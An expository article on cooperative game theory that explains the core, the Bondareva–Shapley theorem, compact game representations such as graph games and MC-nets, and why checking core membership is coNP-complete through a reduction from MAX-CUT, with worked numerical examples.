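# Checking whether a cooperative agreement among AI agents is stable with limited computation

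## What makes a cooperative agreement stable?

In cooperative game theory, an agreement to share the gains of joint work is stable when no group of its parties could do better by leaving and working on their own. The parties, called players, may be people, firms, states or software agents. Francis Edgeworth described such agreements in 1881 as "final settlements", and Donald Gillies brought the idea into game theory in 1959 (Serrano, 2007, *Cooperative Games*). Game theorists now call the set of stable divisions the core. The core is simple to define, but checking whether an actual agreement belongs to it can take an enormous amount of computation, because the number of groups that might leave doubles with each additional player.

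### Players, worths and divisions

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a worth function v. Any non-empty subset of the players is a coalition, including a single player and the full set N, which is called the grand coalition. The worth function assigns each coalition S a number v(S), the amount S can earn on its own. In *On the closest balanced game*, Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues (2026) interpret v(S) as the most that S can guarantee itself whatever the players outside S do. If firms that leave a joint venture can expect a price war, v(S) already includes their losses from it. One number per coalition is not enough when a coalition's earnings depend on how the outsiders group themselves. Serrano mentions richer models for such cases but leaves them aside.

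A single number is enough to describe a coalition only if payoff is transferable, meaning that players can pass value to one another one for one. *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) gives an everyday example where this fails. Two players work together, but only one of them can receive the payment, and the bank charges a fee when that player transfers part of it to the other. The total they have to share then depends on how they share it, so the game must be described by a set of feasible payments for each coalition instead of a number.

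Suppose all n players agree to work together and earn v(N). They still have to divide it. An imputation is a division x that pays out exactly v(N) and gives each player at least what that player could earn alone. Write x(S) for the total that the members of S receive under x. The excess of S is v(S) − x(S), which is what S would gain by leaving. When the excess is positive, S is a blocking coalition: its members could walk out, pay each of themselves what x had promised, and have money left over. The core is the set of imputations that no coalition blocks, or in symbols the imputations for which

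x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

A coalition that receives exactly its worth does not block, since leaving would gain it nothing.

### When the claims add up to too much

*On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (Greco, Malizia and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three players, a, b and c. Each earns 0 alone. Together, a and b can earn 20, a and c can earn 30, and b and c can earn 40. All three together earn 42. If a gets 4, b gets 14 and c gets 24, then b and c receive 38 between them. They could earn 40 as a pair, so they block this division.

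One might hope to repair this by moving a little money to b and c. It cannot work, and a short sum shows why. A division in the core would have to satisfy

x(a) + x(b) ≥ 20,
x(a) + x(c) ≥ 30,
x(b) + x(c) ≥ 40.

Each player appears in two of the three lines, so adding the lines gives twice the total payment on the left and 90 on the right. The three players therefore need at least 45 to satisfy all the pairs, but they have only 42, so the core is empty. Under the division (4, 14, 24), every pair is exactly 2 short, and raising one pair's total lowers another's.

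If the grand coalition instead earns 45 and everything else stays the same, the division (5, 15, 25) pays each pair exactly its worth, so it is in the core. No other division is in the core, because with a total of 45, paying one pair more than its worth means paying another pair less than its worth. With a larger total, the core would contain a region of divisions instead of a single point.

In the game with 42, the most the players can earn if they split up is 40, with b and c earning all of it and a earning nothing. That is 2 less than all three can earn together, so some agreement would make everybody better off than splitting up, yet no agreement is stable. A core can also be empty because the players would earn more in smaller groups than in the grand coalition. Garcia-Segador and colleagues give an example of four companies that estimate a joint profit of 100, with stand-alone profits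 of 32, 25, 27 and 16. The stand-alone profits already add up to 100, so the only imputation pays each company what it would earn alone. The last three companies then receive 68, but they could earn 88 as a trio. With the first company working alone, the four would earn 120 in total.

Serrano gives an example closer to the first sort, a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a bill and the winners divide one unit of benefit. One party has 35 seats and five small parties have 13 each. If the large party gets everything, the five small ones can outvote it and take 0.2 each. The large party can then offer two of them a third each and keep a third for itself. Another coalition can block that division too, and the same is true of any division that replaces it.

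### The Bondareva–Shapley condition

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, independently found the general form of the sum that gave 45. Each coalition S gets a weight w(S) of zero or more, so that for every player the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. Serrano suggests thinking of the weights as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time and splits it among coalitions, and all members of a coalition put in the same share. Coalitions that can use up everybody's time this way form a balanced collection. In the three-player game, each pair can run for half the time, so player a spends half its time with b and half with c, and the others split their time similarly. The three pairs then earn ½ × 20 + ½ × 30 + ½ × 40 = 45.

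The theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable earns more than the grand coalition:

Σ w(S)·v(S) ≤ v(N) for every choice of balancing weights.

The earlier addition proves one half of the theorem. If x is in the core, then v(S) ≤ x(S) for every S. When these inequalities are multiplied by their weights and added, each player's payment appears on the right with total weight 1, so the right-hand side equals v(N).

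The other half of the equivalence follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, which is the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. One linear program finds the smallest total sum that would satisfy every coalition short of the grand one. Another finds the most that the players could earn by dividing their time among those coalitions. The two programs are duals of each other, so their answers are equal. In the example both are 45. The players can satisfy every coalition exactly when v(N) is at least that number, and they can then distribute any surplus as they like. Bludov and Musin note that Bondareva used duality, while Shapley gave a short proof with convex cones. They also point out that the equivalence depends on transferable payoff. Without it, a suitable version of balancedness still guarantees a non-empty core, but games that are not balanced can also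 have a non-empty core.

It is enough to test the minimal balanced collections, which are those that contain no smaller balanced collection. With three players there are five, leaving aside the grand coalition: the four ways of splitting the players into separate groups, and the three pairs at half time. In the game with 42, the four splits earn 0, 20, 30 and 40, so they all pass and only the pairs fail. The list soon becomes unmanageable as players are added, because the number of minimal balanced collections grows faster than exponentially. According to Garcia-Segador and colleagues, the full list is unknown for more than seven players. The theorem therefore describes exactly which games have a stable agreement, but it does not give a quick way to check whether a particular game has one.

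### Three tasks and a billion inequalities

Players who want a stable agreement may already have a proposal and want to know whether anyone will block it. This is the problem of core membership, which asks whether a given imputation is in the core. If they have no proposal, they may want to know whether looking for one is worthwhile. This is the problem of core non-emptiness, which asks whether the core contains any imputation. They may also want a division to sign, which means finding a member of the core. *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (Deng and Papadimitriou, 1994), which began the systematic study of these questions, distinguishes membership from non-emptiness and links non-emptiness to the task of generating a division.

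If one proposal fails the membership test, another might still pass. In the game with 42, the pair b and c is enough to rule out (4, 14, 24), but it takes all three pairs together to show that no proposal would pass. Players who know that the core is non-empty still have to find an agreement in it to sign.

The obvious way to test whether an imputation is in the core is to check that every coalition receives at least its worth. With n players there are 2^n − 1 coalitions, because each player is either in or out and the empty set does not count. An imputation satisfies the inequalities for single players and the grand coalition by definition, which leaves 2^n − n − 2 to check. That is three inequalities for three players (one for each pair), about a thousand for ten players, and about a billion for 30.

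A computer that makes a billion comparisons a second can check an agreement among 30 players in one second. It would need about 36 years for 60 players and about 40 trillion years for 100. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more players in the same time.

### Certificates, P, NP and coNP

Whether a faster method could avoid most of this work is a question for computational complexity theory. The theory classifies problems by how the time to solve them grows with the length of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, and one that takes 2^n needs more than 10^30. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time method solves, and "efficient" usually means "polynomial-time"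 in this theory.

Deng and Papadimitriou point out a problem with measuring running time against the length of the input. If the input lists the worth of every coalition of n players, it has 2^n − 1 entries, and an algorithm that reads the whole list counts as efficient, even though nobody could write the list down for a hundred players. Complexity results about the core are therefore informative for games with a compact representation, which is a description of the worth function much shorter than the full list.

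Many problems not known to be in P have answers that are easy to check once found. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by a specialist in the field, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. Checking a proposed list of 300 names, however, takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. The list is a certificate, which is short evidence that lets anyone confirm the answer quickly. The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. Every problem in P belongs to both, because anyone can confirm the answer by solving the problem quickly, without being given any evidence.

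A single coalition is enough to prove that a division is not in the core. For example, b and c prove that (4, 14, 24) is not in the core, because their shares of 14 and 24 add up to less than 40, the worth of their coalition. With a hundred players, the evidence is still one list of at most a hundred names, and checking it takes one sum and one worth to look up or calculate. Core membership is therefore in coNP, provided that a single worth can be calculated quickly. Proving that a division is in the core is harder. The claim concerns every coalition, so no single one can prove it, and checking them all one by one takes exponential time.

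Checking whether the core is non-empty has a similar asymmetry, but it is less obvious because one blocking coalition rules out only one division. Greco and colleagues proved that whenever the core of an n-player game is empty, there is a set of at most n coalitions whose claims cannot all be met out of v(N). The three pairs in the game with 42 are such a set. This result agrees with the Bondareva–Shapley condition, because a minimal balanced collection never has more than n members.

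In practice too, ruling out better evidence can be much harder than finding good evidence. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units, and anyone with the map data could verify its length. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on a single machine, to prove that no shorter route existed. Similarly, the fact that nobody has managed to block a division doesn't prove that it is stable.

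Complexity theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. For example, if we swap friends and strangers throughout the network in the Facebook problem, a group of 300 mutual friends becomes a group of 300 mutual strangers. A fast method for finding mutual strangers would therefore also give us a fast method for finding mutual friends. To show that a new problem is hard, we translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one, not the other way around.

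A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, is NP-complete. Deciding whether no assignment does is coNP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one NP-complete or coNP-complete problem would give one for all of them, and P would equal NP. Core membership is coNP-complete for most compact representations. If every agreement in the core had a short certificate of membership under one of these representations, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

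All of this assumes that P and NP are different, which was still an open question in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity. If they are different, no polynomial-time method exists for a coNP-complete problem, but that does not establish that the work must grow exponentially. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves at most three variables. Algorithms as fast as the two companies claim would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time for 3-SAT has to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Even that would not settle P versus NP, as Eurasia Review explains, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than polynomial.

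### Fairness and enforcement

An agreement in the core need not be fair. The inequalities depend only on what coalitions could get elsewhere, so a player with poor alternatives may receive very little. The best-known attempt at a fair division is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average amount that player adds on joining the group, taken over all possible orders of joining. Serrano lists the principles from which Shapley derived it, including that players who contribute equally receive equal shares and that a player who contributes nothing receives nothing.

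In the three-player game with a total of 45, player a adds nothing on arriving first, 20 on joining b, 30 on joining c, and 5 on arriving last. The average over the six possible orders is 10, which is a's Shapley value. The same calculation gives b 15 and c 20. But b and c could earn 40 by leaving, more than the 35 they receive together, so they block the Shapley division. The only stable division is (5, 15, 25), which moves half of a's share to c. Players in this game therefore have to choose between stability and the Shapley division. Not every game has this conflict. In a variant of Serrano's parliament where one party holds 90 seats, both the core and the Shapley value give that party everything.

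Cooperative game theory assumes that a coalition can form and that its members will do what they agreed to do. Suppose the agreed division is (5, 15, 25), and c collects the whole 45 and owes 20 of it to the others. Although this division is in the core, that doesn't ensure c will pay them. Contracts, courts or some technical mechanism must enforce the payment. Non-cooperative game theory instead assumes that a player keeps an agreement only when doing so is in its own interest.

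Some results connect the two branches. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure by Motty Perry and Philip Reny in which any player may propose a coalition and a division of its worth at any moment. If all the members accept, they leave with those payments and the rest continue bargaining. When the game and every smaller game within it have a non-empty core, the self-enforcing outcomes in which players ignore the history of the talks are exactly the core divisions. A player in a blocking coalition always has a reason to propose it, and the other members have a reason to accept. Self-interested players can therefore reach a core agreement through this procedure, although it still assumes that an accepted proposal binds the coalition's members.

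## How can the worth of every coalition be written down compactly?

Checking an agreement requires the worths of the coalitions as input. At eight bytes per entry, a complete list fits on a laptop for 30 players but would fill about nine million one-terabyte disks for 60 players.

When the input lists the worth of every coalition, core membership and core non-emptiness both count as easy, but only because the input is already exponentially long. If a short description defines the same game, the same amount of work is exponential in the length of the input. Whether a problem counts as hard therefore depends on both the game and how it is written down.

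No representation can be short for every game. Even if every worth is 0 or 1, there are 2^(2^n − 1) games with n players. Each needs its own description, so some descriptions must be at least 2^n − 1 bits long. Ieong and Shoham (2005) make this point in *Marginal Contribution Nets* and rely on most games of practical interest having structure that shortens the description. They judge a representation by four criteria that often conflict, which are how many games it can express, how much space it takes, how fast its algorithms are, and how easy people find it to use.

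### Graph games

In a graph game, each player is a node, each edge between two players has a positive or negative weight, and a coalition's worth is the total weight of the edges between its members. Deng and Papadimitriou, who studied these games, suggest thinking of cities that share the income from the highways connecting them. Suppose the highway between a and b brings in 4, the one between b and c brings in 3, and the one between c and d loses 1. Then a, b and c together earn 7, all four cities earn 6, and a and c without b earn nothing.

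A graph game with n players needs at most n(n−1)/2 weights, one for each pair. For 100 players, that is 4,950 weights instead of about 10^30 worths, and each worth can be calculated with a single sum.

This compact form can't describe every game, because the worths of the pairs determine all the others. In the game from the previous section, the pairs earn 20, 30 and 40. A graph with those weights would give the three players 90 together, but they earn only 42, so no graph describes this game. A graph can't describe majority rule either, where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains more than half of the players and 0 otherwise. With four or more players, no pair is a majority, so every edge would need weight 0, and the grand coalition would be worth 0 instead of 1. With three players, every edge would need weight 1, and the grand coalition would be worth 3 instead of 1.

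Majority rule is easy to write down in another form, as a list of each player's votes. Six numbers, one 35 and five 13s, describe Serrano's parliament. Deng and Papadimitriou use these weighted majority games to show how much their results depend on the representation. Questions about the core are trivial here, because the core is non-empty exactly when some player belongs to every majority, which can be tested by adding up the votes without each player in turn. Computing the Shapley value, however, is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. In graph games, by contrast, a player's Shapley value is just half the total weight of that player's edges, but checking the core is coNP-complete.

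Researchers are still inventing compact representations for games with a particular structure. *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks* (2026), for instance, introduces one based on weighted directed graphs.

### Marginal contribution nets

Ieong and Shoham wanted a form that could express every game and still be short for many of them. Their marginal contribution net, or MC-net, is a list of rules. Each rule has a pattern, which names players who must be present and players who must be absent, and a value. A coalition's worth is the sum of the values of all the rules whose patterns it fits. Greco and colleagues give an example with two players:

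{a and b} → 5
{b} → 2
{a and not b} → 3

Player a alone satisfies only the third rule and earns 3. Player b alone satisfies only the second and earns 2. Together they satisfy the first two rules and earn 7. The third doesn't apply because it requires b to be absent.

We can write any game as an MC-net by starting with one rule per player, whose value is what that player earns alone. We then add a rule for each pair, whose value is what the pair earns minus the total from the earlier rules that apply to it. We do the same for groups of three, and so on up to the grand coalition. In the game where three players earn 42, the single-player rules have value 0, so we can leave them out. The pair rules have values 20, 30 and 40. These add up to 90 for the grand coalition, so the last rule is {a and b and c} → −48. A graph game is an MC-net that needs no rules for groups larger than two.

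This construction can produce as many as 2^n − 1 rules, which is no better than the full list. Conditions on who is absent sometimes make the net far shorter. Ieong and Shoham take the example of a recommendation system whose users pool what they know about products. A product counts once for a coalition, however many of its members know it. Suppose a, b and c all know a product worth 1. Rules that mention only present players must add 1 for each player, subtract 1 for each pair to undo the double counting, and add 1 back for the trio, seven rules in all. With absence conditions, three are enough:

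{a} → 1
{b and not a} → 1
{c and not a and not b} → 1

Exactly one of these rules applies to each coalition, the one for its alphabetically first member. If n users know the product, this method takes n rules instead of 2^n − 1.

Some games that are easy to describe in words still need enormous MC-nets. *A Tractable and Expressive Class of Marginal Contribution Nets and Its Applications* (Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, 2009) considers a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it has an odd number of members and 0 otherwise. Such a game can arise when a team has to choose one leader and split the rest into two equal groups. The paper proves that an MC-net for this game needs at least ½ × (3/2)^(n/2) rules, which is more than 300 million for 100 players. Rules that mention few players don't help separate odd coalitions from even ones, because adding a player the rule does not mention changes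 whether the coalition is odd or even without affecting whether the rule applies. The net therefore needs rules that mention many players, and it needs a huge number of them because each applies to only a tiny share of the coalitions.

A single rule is enough for this game if patterns may use "exclusive or", which makes a pattern true when an odd number of its players are present. Allowing a plain "or" can help just as much. Suppose a task requires 30 skills and two players have each skill, for a total of 60 players. One rule can require at least one player from every pair. Without "or", the same game takes at least 2^30 rules, about a billion, if no rule may have a negative value.

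More flexible patterns make other calculations harder. With Ieong and Shoham's original rules, the Shapley value can be calculated in time proportional to the size of the net. If patterns can be arbitrary logical formulas, the calculation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Elkind and colleagues propose a compromise, the read-once MC-net, in which a pattern may use "or" and "exclusive or" but may mention each player only once. It can represent the odd-or-even game and the skills game with one rule each, and the Shapley value can still be calculated in polynomial time. The choice of patterns makes no such difference to calculations involving the core.

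*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (Szczepański, 2015) extended read-once rules to games in which a coalition's worth depends on the order in which its members joined. *InfluenceNet* (2025), which predicts Shapley values with machine learning, uses the original kind of rule to describe its games.

### Synergies and separate issues

Carriers can often save money by pooling their trucks and deliveries, but two carriers that operate in different cities gain nothing by merging, so there is no need to work out a separate worth for the merged company. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* (2003), used this observation to design a representation that lists only the coalitions whose members earn more together than they could by splitting up. Any other coalition is worth the most it can earn by splitting into coalitions on the list. Players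 with no entry of their own earn 0 alone.

Suppose the listed pairs are a and b, worth 10; b and c, worth 12; and c and d, worth 8. The trio a, b and c earns 12, because b can work in only one pair. All four players earn 18 by pairing a with b and c with d. These three numbers determine the worth of all 15 nonempty coalitions.

The list also shortens the test for blocking coalitions. If all four players received less than 18 in total, then a and b would receive less than 10 or c and d less than 8, so at least one listed pair would block as well. The same argument works for any coalition, so testing the listed ones is enough.

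Calculating a single coalition's worth can be the hard part, because finding the best split is NP-hard in general, including for the grand coalition. Players can quickly confirm that no coalition would gain by leaving a proposed division, but they may be unable to confirm that the division adds up to exactly v(N), as an imputation must.

The form is also limited to superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never earn less after merging. The recommendation game is not superadditive, because two users who know the same product earn 1 each alone but only 1 together. A synergy list would give the pair at least 2. Some superadditive games fit the form but need very long lists. If every pair of players in a graph game has an edge of positive weight, splitting a coalition always loses the edges between its parts. Every coalition of two or more players therefore has its own synergy, and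 the list needs 2^n − n − 1 entries.

A year later, Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Computing Shapley Values, Manipulating Value Division Schemes, and Checking Core Membership* (2004), proposed dividing the game into separate issues, such as tasks. Many groups face several issues that each concern only a few players. Each issue has a small table with an entry for every combination of the players it concerns. A coalition's worth is the sum of what its members earn on each issue, as listed in these tables. With 30 players and 40 tasks that concern three players each, the tables have 40 × 8 = 320 entries, compared with about a billion in the full list. A graph game is the special case in which every edge is an issue for two players.

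Every game fits this form, because a game that cannot be divided can be treated as a single issue involving all the agents, with a table that lists the worth of every coalition. The recommendation game needs such a table when all n users know the same product, although an MC-net can represent it with only n rules. Ieong and Shoham showed that an MC-net, by contrast, never needs more than about n times the space of the issue tables.

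### Worths that take work to calculate

Carriers can also write down the routing problem itself and calculate each coalition's worth when it is needed, instead of solving routing problems in advance to build a synergy list. In the linear production games that Owen introduced in 1975, players pool resources such as labour and materials, and a coalition's worth is the most it can earn from its pool, which is found by solving a linear program. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so each worth is quick to calculate. The core of such a game is also never empty.

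Neither property holds in general when some decisions have to be whole numbers. Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın study such games in *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026) and mention towns that jointly pay for infrastructure. Suppose three towns have 6 million each, and a pumping station costs 10 million and brings a benefit of 1. One town cannot afford a station, two can buy one, and all three together can still buy only one. The worths are 0, 1 and 1, the same as in majority rule with three players. The core is empty because the three pairs, each working half the time, would earn 1.5 in total, more than the 1 that all three towns earn together. If the towns could buy fractions of a station, they would earn 0.6 alone, 1.2 in pairs and 1.8 together, and an equal split would be stable.

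A compact description must include a rule for building any coalition's optimisation problem from its members' data. Lee and colleagues call this rule a coalition policy. Specifying a separate problem for each coalition would be no improvement on listing every coalition's worth, since any number is the optimum of some trivial problem. The policy also determines which budgets the members combine, which decisions they make jointly and which constraints stay with individual members, so the same players can have different games under different policies. For example, members may combine their budgets but also face a limit on their joint use of each item. If that limit is the sum of their individual limits, merging coalitions never lowers their total worth. A tighter limit can make a large coalition earn less than its parts would separately.

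Calculating the worth of a single coalition in such a game can be NP-hard, which is a separate difficulty from the number of coalitions. Even players who suspect a particular group of planning to leave may be unable to work out exactly what it would earn.

### Translating one form into another

Greco and colleagues define compact representations in general terms so that they can prove results about many forms at once. Under their definition, a compact representation consists of a way to encode games and a function that takes an encoding and a coalition and returns the coalition's worth. In the simpler version of the definition, this function must be computable in polynomial time. Graph games, MC-nets and issue tables all satisfy this version.

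The broader version allows worths to be computed in nondeterministic polynomial time. Finding a coalition's worth may be hard, but anyone given the right number and a short certificate can confirm it quickly. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) explains that many problems keep the same complexity under this version, because anyone who presents a blocking coalition as evidence can also present its worth and the certificate for that worth.

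The certificate has to prove that the number is exactly right, which rules out many optimisation games. A delivery plan proves that a coalition can earn at least a certain amount, but it doesn't rule out a better plan, just as finding the Swedish tour did not prove that it was optimal. If every NP-hard optimisation problem had short proofs of optimality, NP would equal coNP. However, a lower bound is enough to show that an imputation is unstable. If some plan earns a coalition more than its members receive, they would gain by leaving, even if nobody knows the best plan.

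Greco and colleagues also define one form as at least as expressive and succinct as another if a polynomial-time algorithm can translate every game from the old form into the new one without changing any coalition's worth. The new form is at least as expressive because every game has a translation. The new description is at most polynomially longer because the algorithm runs in polynomial time. MC-nets meet this condition relative to graph games because each edge can be turned into a rule. For example, an edge of weight 7 between a and b becomes {a and b} → 7. The reverse translation is impossible because MC-nets can express majority rule and graph games cannot.

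Such a translation from one form to another also reduces the first form's core problem to the second's, so the second problem is at least as hard. Checking the core of a graph game is coNP-complete, so the same problem is coNP-hard for MC-nets. It is also coNP-hard for issue tables and for the most general form that Deng and Papadimitriou consider, an algorithm that returns the worth of any coalition, since such an algorithm can sum edge weights. A fast method for MC-nets also works for graph games, but a fast method for graph games may not work for MC-nets.

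The full list can express every graph game, but writing it takes exponential time, so the hardness of graph games does not carry over to it. The hardness does not carry over to synergy lists either, because they cannot express some graph games and need exponentially many entries for others. The main forms compare as follows.

| Representation | Size for n players | Games it can express | Cost of one worth |
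|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 2^n − 1 numbers | All | One look-up |
| Graph game | At most n(n−1)/2 weights | Those whose worths are sums over pairs | One sum |
| Weighted majority game | n vote counts | Weighted majority rules | One sum |
| MC-net | One pattern and value per rule; some games need exponentially many rules | All | One pass through the rules |
| Synergy list | One number per coalition with synergy; exponentially many for some games | Superadditive games | NP-hard in general |
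| Issue tables | 2^k entries for an issue that concerns k players | All, if an issue may concern everybody | One look-up per issue |
| Integer programming game | The players' data and a coalition policy | Depends on the policy | NP-hard in general |

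## How hard is it to check a proposed agreement?

Core membership is coNP-complete even for graph games, which are among the simplest compact games. Deng and Papadimitriou proved this by showing that the check can amount to searching for a particular way to cut the graph in two. A game with four agents illustrates most of their short proof.

### Four agents

Suppose agents a, b, c and d can work together. The edges ab and cd each have weight 5, and the edges ad and bc each have weight 3. The edges ac and bd each have weight −2, perhaps because the agents in those pairs get in each other's way. All four agents together earn 12, the sum of the six weights. An agent alone earns nothing, a pair earns the weight of its edge, and any three agents earn 6.

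If the agents divide the 12 equally, each gets 3. Every pair then receives 6, and no pair could earn more than 5. Every trio receives 9 and could earn only 6. No coalition blocks, so the equal division is in the core. Checking this directly takes ten comparisons, six for the pairs and four for the trios.

Now suppose that a and b get 2 each, while c and d get 4 each. This also adds up to 12, but a and b receive 4 together and could earn 5 on their own, so they block the division. That one comparison is enough to prove the division unstable, even though none of the other nine coalitions would gain by leaving.

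If the weights of ad and bc fall from 3 to 1, the four agents earn only 8 together. The pair a and b can still earn 5, and so can c and d. No division of 8 can give each pair 5, so the core is empty.

### From coalitions to cuts

The proof starts from the Shapley value, which in a graph game gives each player half the total weight of that player's edges. If the players join one at a time, an edge between i and j adds its weight when the second of the two arrives. Each of them arrives second in half of all possible orders, so each gets half the weight on average. In the first four-agent game, every agent has edges of weight 5, 3 and −2, which add up to 6, so the Shapley value is the equal division (3, 3, 3, 3).

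The next step is to compare what a coalition S receives under this division with what it could earn alone. If both ends of an edge are in S, both halves of its weight go to members of S, who would also earn that weight on their own. If only one end is in S, the coalition gets half the weight, but would get none of it after leaving. Edges between two outsiders make no difference either way. Writing cut(S) for the total weight of the edges between S and everybody else, the Shapley value gives S

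v(S) + ½ cut(S),

so the excess of S is −½ cut(S). A coalition blocks the Shapley division exactly when the cut around it has negative weight. For the four agents, the numbers are as follows.

| Coalition | Worth | Receives | Excess | Weight of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single agent | 0 | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| a and b, or c and d | 5 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| a and d, or b and c | 3 | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| a and c, or b and d | −2 | 6 | −8 | 16 |
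| Any three agents | 6 | 9 | −3 | 6 |

After ad and bc fall to 1, the cut between {a, b} and {c, d} weighs −2 − 2 + 1 + 1 = −2, so each pair would gain 1 by leaving if the 8 were divided equally.

When the Shapley division fails, one might hope that some other division would pass. In a graph game none can. Every edge lies inside S, outside S or across the cut, so

v(N) = v(S) + v(N∖S) + cut(S),

where N∖S is the coalition of all players outside S. If the cut is negative, S and the other players would earn more apart than together. The payments to the two groups add up to v(N) under any division, so at least one group must receive less than its worth. The core is therefore non-empty exactly when the graph has no negative cut, and in that case the Shapley value is in it. Deng and Papadimitriou call the Shapley value "the most likely member of the core" for this reason.

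Graph games are unusual because their core is empty only if the players would earn more in two separate groups. In the three-player game worth 42, no split into separate groups would earn more than the grand coalition, but the core is still empty because the three pairs have overlapping claims that cannot all be met.

### The reduction from MAX-CUT

There are 2^(n−1) − 1 ways to cut a graph of n agents in two, which is seven for four agents and about 6 × 10^29 for a hundred. Deciding whether any cut is negative is trivial if no weight is negative, because then no cut can be. Deng and Papadimitriou showed that the problem is NP-complete when the graph can have both positive and negative weights.

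The proof is by reduction from MAX-CUT, which was already known to be NP-complete. An instance of MAX-CUT consists of a graph with non-negative whole-number edge weights and a number K. The problem is to decide whether the nodes can be split into two groups so that the total weight of the edges between the groups is more than K.

Reversing the sign of every weight turns heavy cuts into very negative ones. But it also makes light cuts slightly negative, and only the cuts heavier than K should count. Two extra nodes, p and q, solve this problem. Let n be the number of original nodes and M the total weight of the original edges. The new graph has three kinds of edges:

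- each original edge, with its sign reversed
- an edge of weight M from p to every original node, and another from q to every original node
- an edge of weight K − nM between p and q

Consider a cut with p on one side and q on the other. Each original node is on the same side as one of them, so exactly one of its two edges of weight M crosses the cut. These crossing edges contribute nM in total, and the edge between p and q adds K − nM, bringing the total to K. The original edges that cross the cut subtract their combined weight, C, so the whole cut weighs K − C, which is negative exactly when C is greater than K.

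If p and q are on the same side, at least one original node is on the other side, and both of its edges of weight M cross the cut. These two edges contribute 2M, and the original edges can subtract at most M, so the cut cannot be negative. The new graph therefore has a negative cut if and only if the original graph has a cut heavier than K. Building the new graph takes polynomial time because it adds only two nodes and 2n + 1 edges to the original.

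(The published proof concludes that the original cut weighs "at least K". A cut of exactly K would give a new cut of weight 0, which is not negative. Because the weights are whole numbers, using K − 1 in place of K repairs this.)

For example, suppose the original graph is a triangle with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and edges of weight 1. The heaviest cut separates one node from the other two and weighs 2, so the answer to MAX-CUT is yes for K = 1 and no for K = 2. With K = 1, the translation produces a graph with three edges of weight −1, six edges of weight 3, and an edge of weight 1 − 9 = −8 between p and q. The cut that separates p and 1 from the other three nodes weighs 9 − 8 − 2 = −1.

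In the game this graph defines, five players share a total of 7. The Shapley value is 2 for each of players 1, 2 and 3, and ½ each for p and q. Players p and 1 together receive 2½ but could earn 3 on their own, so they block this division. With K = 2, the edge between p and q has weight −7, the same cut has weight 0, and no coalition blocks.

An imputation must give each player at least what that player would earn alone, which is 0 in a graph game. The Shapley value meets this requirement in every game that the translation produces, because each original node has two edges of weight M, which outweigh its negative edges, and the weights of p's edges add up to K, as do those of q's edges. The hardness result therefore holds even when the proposed agreement must be an imputation.

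Core membership is coNP-hard for graph games. A fast method for testing whether an imputation is in the core would also solve MAX-CUT, because we could translate a MAX-CUT instance into a graph game and test that game's Shapley value. Membership is also in coNP, because a blocking coalition is a certificate of instability, so the problem is coNP-complete. Core non-emptiness is coNP-complete by the same argument, with a negative cut as the certificate that the core is empty.

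The Shapley value is an ordinary way to divide the payoff in a graph game, and agents can compute it in about n² steps. They also know that it is stable if any stable agreement exists. But they have no efficient general method for checking whether it is stable.

### How firm is "unless P = NP"?

The result depends on MAX-CUT being hard, and hardness assumptions sometimes fail. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two assumptions that many other hardness results relied on. However, both concerned problems that already had polynomial-time algorithms, and the new speed-ups do not extend to satisfiability.

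The assumption that P and NP differ has, if anything, gained support. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials with arithmetic operations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that P ≠ NP does not automatically follow, but that the theorist Scott Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. The Oxford researcher Varun Kanade, cited in 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), says that such a proof will still require new methods.

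### One coalition against all of them

The names a and b and the numbers 5 and 4 are enough to prove that (2, 2, 4, 4) is unstable. Stability is harder to prove, though some stable agreements have short proofs. In the original four-agent game, the only edges that could make a cut negative are ac and bd, with weight −2 each. Any cut that separates a from c must also cross ad or cd, because these two edges form a path from a to c. We can set aside 2 units of weight on each of them to make up for ac. Similarly, 2 units on bc and 2 on cd make up for bd. This uses 2 of the 3 units on ad, 2 of the 3 on bc, and 4 of the 5 on cd. No unit is counted twice, so no cut can be negative, and (3, 3, 3, 3) is stable.

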